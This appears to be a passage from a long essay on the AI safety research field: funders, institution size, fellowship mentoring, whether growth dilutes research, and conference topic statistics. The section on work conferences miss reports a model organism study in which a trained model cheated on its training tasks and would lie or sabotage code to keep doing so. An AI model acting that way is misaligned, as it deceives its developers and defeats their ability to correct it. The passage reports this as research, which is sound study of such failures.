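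A funder who wanted more work on control could look first to people with related skills. The tracker lists 53 papers on monitoring AI systems and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. People who work on these topics would have less to learn than someone who proves theorems about learning algorithms. Fellows who have not yet chosen a specialty should be even easier to recruit, provided there are mentors who work on control.

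### Do institutions need a minimum size?

People who favour concentrating money often say that a research group needs a critical mass, a minimum size below which its members have too little contact to produce important work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that many small groups fail to reach it. If the people who favour concentration are right, helping dozens of small AI safety organisations start up would be a mistake.

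Data on output per researcher offer little support for a size threshold. In *The emergence of heterogeneous scaling in research institutions*, Burghardt, He and colleagues (2021) studied thousands of institutions in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology, and found that papers per researcher were about the same whatever an institution's size. Larger institutions had more collaborations per person because they formed larger teams. In physics and sociology, papers from institutions where collaborations increased fastest with size were cited somewhat more, but the relationship was weak and did not appear in computer science or mathematics.

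Servedio and colleagues found that regions attracted newcomers at a rate that rose smoothly with their size in semiconductors, stem cells and internet research. If regions needed a critical mass, the rate should have jumped once they passed a certain size. A semiconductor region with ten times as many researchers was about six times as likely to attract the next one. This evidence applies to regions rather than institutes, since a region with 50 researchers could have them all in one institute or spread across ten.

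Together, the two studies put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that small organisations can't be productive, although neither measured the quality of small institutions' best work. McAleese's list has 67 active technical AI safety organisations, with an average of nine full-time staff. Burghardt and colleagues found that in computer science, a fourfold increase in researchers goes with slightly more than twice as many institutions, so the average institution nearly doubles in size. If AI safety followed the same pattern, its organisations would grow without any funder forcing them to merge.

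Fixed costs are a better reason to worry about small organisations. Suppose a group of nine needs two people, or 22% of its staff, to manage computing, contracts and security. An institute of 90 might need five people for the same tasks, which is less than 6% of its staff. Testing unreleased models raises these costs, because companies will want assurance that outsiders can keep the models secure. Small groups could share these services through a host organisation, as many fellowships and independent researchers already do, and still choose their own research.

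### Fellowships and the supply of mentors

Training fellowships have become a major way to organise AI safety research, as well as to enter the field. When the tracker assigned each safety paper to the organisation that led the work, MATS, a training fellowship, came first with 48 papers. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. This ranking favours fellowships, because the tracker counted them as hosts even if authors mentioned them only in the acknowledgements. When every author's employer is counted instead, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often coauthor and supervise work that others lead, so fellowships partly depend on companies letting their staff help.

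These figures show that fellows publish, but not that they publish because of the fellowships. Some fellows would have written similar papers in a doctoral programme. The share of MATS alumni who stay in AI safety has the same limitation.

Mentors' time may limit how far fellowships can grow. If 2,000 fellows a year each spend three months in a programme and need half a day of a mentor's time each week, they will need the equivalent of 50 full-time mentors. That is 8% of the 600 technical staff on McAleese's list, but if only a quarter of those staff have enough experience to supervise, each would have to spend a third of their working time on it. That share is too high if many mentors come from universities or other places the list misses, and too low if fellows need more attention.

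Mentoring takes time from established researchers, who are also best able to judge new directions. But newcomers whose first paper has an established coauthor are more likely to keep publishing, so cutting mentoring to save time could waste the money spent on recruitment. Programmes could pay experienced people to supervise full-time for a year, or have former fellows supervise small groups with a senior adviser. Programmes should also publish how many fellows each mentor has and how often mentors and fellows meet.

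### One large funder or several

Coefficient Giving, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the tracker. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. By this measure, Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding of the field. But the 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers in the tracker, so the field as a whole depends on it less than that dominance might suggest. Dependence is probably greatest among independent researchers and in topics that companies and universities have little reason to support.

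A dominant funder has advantages. It can see most of the applications, notice when groups are about to duplicate each other's work, and move money quickly when a new problem appears. Applicants can write one proposal instead of several. Aagaard and colleagues describe similar arguments for concentrating grants. Advocates such as Hicks and Katz want funders to back the most productive researchers, and critics of spreading NIH money more widely complained that it would mean more reviewing.

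The case against concentrating funding is that research is hard to predict. Fortin and Currie treat each grant holder as an experiment, so supporting more of them gives more chances of an important result. Their reasoning about grant holders also applies to funders. Suppose each funder rejects half of all good but unusual proposals. If a researcher can apply to three funders who judge independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the three share the same opinions, it is still 50%. Adding funders therefore does little good if they hire from the same circle and ask the same advisers.

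Having several independent funders also makes it more likely that someone will fund a project that could do harm, such as publishing a method that helps attackers more than defenders. If three funders decide independently and each mistakenly approves 10% of such projects, the chance that at least one approves a given project is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Funders can reduce this risk by consulting each other about possible harm while deciding separately whether a project is promising.

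A large funder can get some of this independence without a rival funder. It could give part of its budget to several people who disagree with its own staff, and let each make grants without the others' approval. It could also fund a random sample of the proposals its reviewers disagreed about most. If those projects did as well as the ones every reviewer liked, the funder would learn that agreement among its reviewers is a poor predictor of a project's success.

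## Is AI safety research becoming less productive as it grows?

AI safety researchers have argued about this question since at least 2022, mostly on online forums. Advocates of growth say it is unsurprising that the problem remains unsolved, because so few people have worked on it. Sceptics answer that newcomers have made it harder to think well in the field.

AI safety has no agreed measure of progress, so nobody can settle the question by calculating research productivity. The claim that growth has diluted the field combines several complaints that need different evidence: that the average researcher has got worse, that the best researchers work in worse conditions, and that the field as a whole has fewer new ideas.

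### The case for growth and a reply

A 2022 forum post described a retreat where the researchers all seemed to think that either most or all AI safety research was useless. The post attributed the lack of progress partly to the field's small size. About 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, but an important discovery usually takes thousands of scientists and several decades. The post called for tens of thousands of people to work on the problem.

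*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar case. It uses an estimate of 300 technical safety researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom about seven were on its team for overseeing advanced systems. But the company apparently wanted to hire more and couldn't find enough great researchers, so a shortage of talent may have limited the field more than a shortage of jobs.

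These figures show that the effort was small, but not that a hundred times as many people would have made close to a hundred times as much progress.

One reader of the 2022 post, who interviews leading researchers, thought growth would make things worse. Interviewees often, though not always, complained that their surroundings had become less useful for research as people with less background joined. Many of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. The reader expected 10,000 researchers to chase stand-ins for progress, as cognitive psychologists had chased statistical significance, and to explore less as pressure to conform grew.

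The reader's examples are weaker than the reported complaints. The reader thought the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would have been less successful with 10,000 employees, but it collapsed in November 2022 because of a fraud that a larger and more ordinary staff might have noticed. Another example was the Covid pandemic, in which governments copied one another's policies even though more countries and scientists than ever could have tried something different. But governments can forbid unusual experiments, while AI safety researchers can at most decline to fund or praise them.

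The post's author replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organisations, each with its own small circle. This fits the theories of creative groups, none of which sets a maximum size for a field. The sceptical reader doubted that the circles would stay independent, because most newcomers need mentors and want to belong to one community. Separate startups can tell from their profits who is succeeding, but AI safety researchers have no comparable measure. This seems the best argument in the exchange, because people are more likely to copy whatever their seniors admire when they have no clear measure of success.

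### Did outside pressure change the field?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, blames the field's growth less than its members' wish for approval. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of retrospectives, he argues that people in the field originally thought about advanced AI with unusual clarity but gradually gave that up, first to recruit prestigious allies and later to fit in with mainstream machine learning.

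The early field grew out of the rationalist community, a group of bloggers and readers on the forum LessWrong. Richard Ngo thinks they were looking for new concepts that would explain intelligence in general, much as Newton's concepts explained motion. He thinks most alignment researchers now work as engineers, improving the systems companies already have, and that their work has done a lot to make AI more capable. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he names early LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as examples of the most productive kind of intellectual environment, one that encourages unusual thinking.

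His most concrete evidence is about funding. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he credits with founding the field. MIRI received less than 9% of the total, although its grant was more than seven times the $500,000 it had received from Open Philanthropy the year before. This is good evidence that one funder's preferences helped determine which kinds of work grew fastest. A funder with different preferences could have expanded the field just as quickly while favouring theory.

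Ngo's comparison of the early and later fields is harder to accept. His list of early achievements includes prediction markets and the beginnings of cryptocurrency, which have little to do with AI safety. He is comparing one community's best ideas on many subjects with typical recent work in AI safety. He also calls early results in decision theory deep, but concedes that nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes their depth obvious.

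He now specializes in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. He acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the outcome, though he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety. One early contributor to agent foundations told him that it has little to do with aligning the AI systems companies are building now.

Another critic questioned how clear the early thinking had been. Around 2013, MIRI planned to build a safe, self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Ngo agreed that this was important but doubted that it summed up MIRI's strategy fairly. He added that the plan would have failed without doing much harm, because its first step was to solve the theory. Both could be right, since a small group can have original ideas and a bad plan. The episode is a good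 reason not to assume that a small community thinks clearly, but it doesn't show whether the ideas became less original as more people joined.

Ngo thinks the field is repeating its mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a response to his series, quotes his complaint that people now give up clear thinking about politics to conform, as they once did with clear thinking about AI.

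If the field's size causes conformity, researchers on crowded topics should produce more similar work than researchers on small topics in the same year. If the prestige of machine learning causes conformity, people should write more conventionally for conferences than on forums, regardless of how many others work on their topic. Comparing papers and forum posts by the same people could test both predictions.

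### Are newcomers weaker?

Newcomers who join through the MATS fellowship are the easiest to study. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* reports that MATS fellows have become much better over time, judging by mentors' feedback, coding test scores and the acceptance rate. The coding scores are probably the most comparable between years, although they measure only one skill. Mentors' feedback is harder to compare because the mentors change between rounds, and their expectations may change too.

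The acceptance rate is an ambiguous measure because it depends on who else applies. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay on the field's progress, applications to MATS rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024. If there were 60 places each time, the programme would have taken the top 13% of applicants and then the top 5%. If applicants were equally able in both years and selection was perfect, the average fellow in 2024 would have been about 0.4 standard deviations more able than the average fellow in 2023. But if all the additional applicants were well below the cut-off, the fellows would have been no better than before.

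Lermen quotes Oliver Habryka, who has a lower opinion of the fellows and says that by the end of a MATS programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Lermen attended the fourth and eighth rounds and thinks this is "somewhat true". But he recalls that people strongly motivated by this risk were the exception in both rounds. If so, the programme's weakness is persistent and isn't growing.

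The fellows may therefore have become better engineers without better understanding the purpose of the research. That would still help them run experiments that someone else has designed, but it would help much less with choosing the question, which is also where AI agents have done badly.

Able newcomers could also work on the wrong things. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field selects people who work on easy problems, and that individual newcomers also tend to drift away from hard ones. Such selection is plausible because someone working on an easy problem has results to show at the next job interview. The drift, if it happens, should be visible in programmes' records. Experts could rate the difficulty of the projects people proposed in their applications and the projects they were working on two years later, without knowing which was which.

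It is hard to compare newcomers fairly with the founders. When hardly anyone took risks from AI seriously, most people who joined the field must have cared about the subject a great deal. But according to the 2022 post, the field's odd reputation may also have put off many talented people.

Nobody seems to have directly compared people who entered the field early with those who entered late, although doing so would take little work. A fellowship that has asked applicants the same question for several years, such as how an advanced AI might come to deceive its developers, could remove names and dates from the answers and have experts grade them in random order. Later applicants have more published explanations to learn from, so the grades would measure preparation rather than talent.

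### Do the best researchers work in worse conditions?

This part of the dilution claim has the most serious consequences, because a few people may account for much of a young field's progress. The evidence for it is mostly personal testimony. Besides the complaints from 2022, one forum commenter describes the frustration of explaining to tens or hundreds of newcomers why a line of research will fail, then watching nearly all of them pursue it anyway.

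Such complaints show how people feel, but they are a poor measure of change. The sceptical reader didn't say how many researchers had complained, and there seem to be no similar interviews from the field's early years. Some of the interviewees may also have become more pessimistic about the problem itself. As noted in the 2022 post, people who come to believe alignment is nearly impossible will find every new idea unpromising, whoever else has joined the field.

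Publication lists can't settle the question either. In computer science as a whole, established authors published more while many newcomers entered the field. If the same happened in AI safety, a founder with six students might appear on more papers than ever while having no uninterrupted day to think. A founder who has stopped writing papers, meanwhile, may still be giving other people good ideas in conversation.

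Funding can shape people's work regardless of how many newcomers arrive. A researcher at one small group recalls that in early 2023 he and his colleagues saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out their reasoning. They kept these ideas to themselves to avoid speeding up AI development. For the next few years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he thinks it might have become larger and better known if it had pursued the ideas. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026.

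One group's experience is weak evidence, and the group may have struggled for other reasons. But if he is right, funders and employers reward visible results over restraint. Reducing the number of newcomers wouldn't change that, because funders and employers could do the same in a field of 50 people as easily as in one of 5,000.

Funders could collect the missing evidence by asking experienced grantees once a year how much of a typical week they spent on their own research, supervision, reviewing and recruitment. Several years of answers would show whether growth is taking research time from the researchers it most depends on. Funders should promise not to use the answers in grant decisions, because otherwise grantees will report what they think the funder wants to hear.

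A field can gain research overall even if its founders spend more time on supervision. If a founder gives up ten hours a week to supervise three newcomers, and they do good work that they couldn't have done alone, the field has probably gained. The field loses research when the founder would otherwise have had an idea that nobody else was likely to have. A survey of working hours cannot show whether this has happened.

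### Does the field have fewer new ideas?

The sceptical reader of 2022 also thought the number of promising new research agendas had fallen a lot over the previous five years. Someone else objected that groups and agendas were multiplying. The sceptic agreed about the groups but said basically all of their agendas were at least five years old. For example, the sceptic counted work on getting a model to reveal what it knows as a version of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided.

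This disagreement is useful because it predates most of the field's growth. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical staff doubled by McAleese's estimate, and the yearly number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences grew about fifteenfold. If a larger field explores less, its range of topics should have narrowed as it grew.

The public tracker of those conferences gives each safety paper from 2019 to 2026 one main topic:

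| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
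| Safety of several AI systems together | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control, strategy, model organisms, biological risk and AI welfare | 27 | 1.2% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing. These shifts count against the prediction that growth would reduce exploration, at least at conferences.

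The appearance of new topics doesn't show that growth increased exploration. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and gave researchers a new kind of system to study, so new topics would probably have emerged even if nobody had joined the field. A sceptic could also say that the topics are new only to conferences, because people worried about deceptive AI long before they could run experiments on it.

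A simple measure of variety is

effective number of topics = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If papers were spread evenly over all 17 of the tracker's topics, the result would be 17. The actual shares give 6.1, so the literature is about as varied as one divided equally among six topics. A single figure for all eight years can't show a trend. To look for one, an analyst would have to calculate the figure for each year, from samples of equal size. The measure also ignores variety within a topic, so two interpretability papers count as the same even if they share only the aim of explaining a model's behaviour.

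#### Work that conferences miss

The tracker covers only accepted conference papers, so it probably undercounts the newest topics most. Control and model organisms hardly appear in it, yet *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats both as important areas of recent progress.

The conference counts can be a poor guide to what researchers consider important, as an example from November 2025 shows. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in a careless way that another company might have used by mistake. The resulting model behaved well in most situations, but it persistently cheated on its training tasks and would lie or sabotage code to keep doing so. Researchers can now use a realistic case like this to check whether their methods would detect the problem. Models made for this kind of study, called model organisms, are the subject of about one in 470 papers in the tracker.

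Agent foundations is also easy to undercount because many of its researchers publish on forums. An analyst could estimate how much work is missing by taking the reading lists of several fellowships and checking what share of the readings on each topic the tracker contains. If it contained most of the readings on robustness but hardly any on agent foundations or control, those topics' paper counts would not be comparable.

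Ideas that people keep private for safety reasons don't appear at conferences or on forums. If researchers have become more cautious as AI has become more capable, the published record will make the field look less inventive than it is.

#### Deciding what counts as new

Counting agendas has the opposite weakness. Another forum commenter argued that in a fast-growing field without strict standards, people can gain status by announcing new directions and coining terms for them. The number of agendas would then rise faster than the number of ideas. The 2022 sceptic avoided this problem by grouping similar agendas, but anyone can conclude that nothing is new if they make the groups broad enough.

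A fairer count would use a rule that both sides accepted in advance. For example, an agenda might count as new if it suggests an experiment or proof that no earlier agenda would have led anyone to attempt. Experts outside the dispute could apply the rule to a list of agendas with their names removed.

Ngo would set a higher standard. He thinks agent foundations research consistently aims at new scientific concepts, and that some parts of interpretability might lead to them. By that standard, between 1% and 29% of the tracker's safety papers aim at the right kind of progress. Even if the share is in the lower part of this range, the number of attempts could still be growing. If only a tenth of interpretability papers aim at new concepts, that is about 66 papers, more than twice the number on agent foundations.

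But Ngo also says that conceptual work is usually hard to judge until later. He could be right that today's researchers are neglecting the most important ideas, but nobody would be able to confirm it for years. The same uncertainty applies to his praise for the early work.

Nobody seems to have applied a measure of novelty to the field's papers and forum posts together. So far, there is reasonable evidence that the range of topics has widened since 2022, but very little about whether the best new ideas are as good as the early ones.

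### Comparing the effort with steam engines and Apollo

Some researchers have tried to judge progress directly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which ranks the possible difficulty of alignment from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in between. P versus NP is an unsolved question in mathematics about whether every problem whose solution a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. The essay's author asked chatbots to estimate how many person-years each task had taken:

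| Task | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | About 55 years | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The author thinks that AI safety is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than the Apollo program, and that the work is 10% to 20% complete. The author calls this estimate a gut feeling.

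The estimate for AI safety is very uncertain, because different chatbots gave ranges as far apart as 3,800–12,600 and 12,000–26,000 for similar questions. McAleese's staff count offers a rough check. If a field with 1,100 full-time equivalents had always grown by 40% a year, it would have accumulated

1,100 / ln 1.4 ≈ 3,300 person-years

The bottom of the range is therefore close to what the staff lists imply. The top would require more than eight times as much work, mostly by people who are not on the lists.

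The comparison with steam engines also depends on which jobs are included. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years in the steam estimate, while inventors, scientists and safety engineers account for roughly 2,600 to 9,500. AI safety may already have used more person-years of research than that second group. A comparison meant to show whether researchers have become less productive should count only research and leave routine inspection for a separate comparison.

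If alignment resembles P versus NP, the number of person-years spent on it hardly matters. P versus NP has received less work than steam safety and remains unsolved, because the difficulty seems to lie in finding the right idea. People who think alignment needs a similar breakthrough tend to be less impressed by the field's growth.

### Progress or good luck?

Even a reliable estimate of how much of the problem remains would not show how much researchers had achieved. The essay's author has become much more optimistic in recent years, partly because language models turned out to be easier to align than the systems people had expected. Researchers used to worry that nobody could write down human values precisely enough to teach them to a machine. Language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, so that worry faded without anyone in AI safety having to solve the problem.

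Ngo attributes most of the good news to this kind of luck. A researcher who leads a team at Anthropic agrees that luck played a large part but thinks safety work has helped too. The distinction matters for judging growth because, if the problem became easier by itself, progress per researcher would have risen even if new recruits contributed nothing.

Comparing models from companies that spend very different amounts on safety could help show whether good behaviour comes from research or luck. A sceptic on one forum claims that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, and concludes that safety teams have made little difference, but offers no test results. Even if the claim is true, companies can copy published safety methods, so the similarity might mean that the research has spread successfully. Removing particular safety methods from a model's training and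 measuring how much worse it behaves would be more informative.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress on the remaining problems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, researchers say parts of alignment have proved easier than people feared, but the hardest part remains untouched. Jan Leike describes the field as working "on easy mode" while models are not yet much more capable than people. If the remaining work is harder, progress per researcher will fall regardless of who joins the field.

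*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* bases its forecast of progress on accumulated person-years, so the forecast depends heavily on the returns to growth. If the field keeps growing at about 20% a year, in five years it will have accumulated roughly two and a half times as many person-years as it has now. If alignment is 10% complete today, the author reasons, it will then be about 25% complete. Growth of 50% a year would multiply the total by four and bring alignment to about 40%.

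This reasoning assumes that each new person-year achieves as much as earlier ones, which is what the two sides of the dilution dispute disagree about. If progress grew only with the square root of total effort, alignment would be 16% complete after five years at the current growth rate and 20% complete at the faster one. Faster recruitment would then add 4 percentage points instead of 15.
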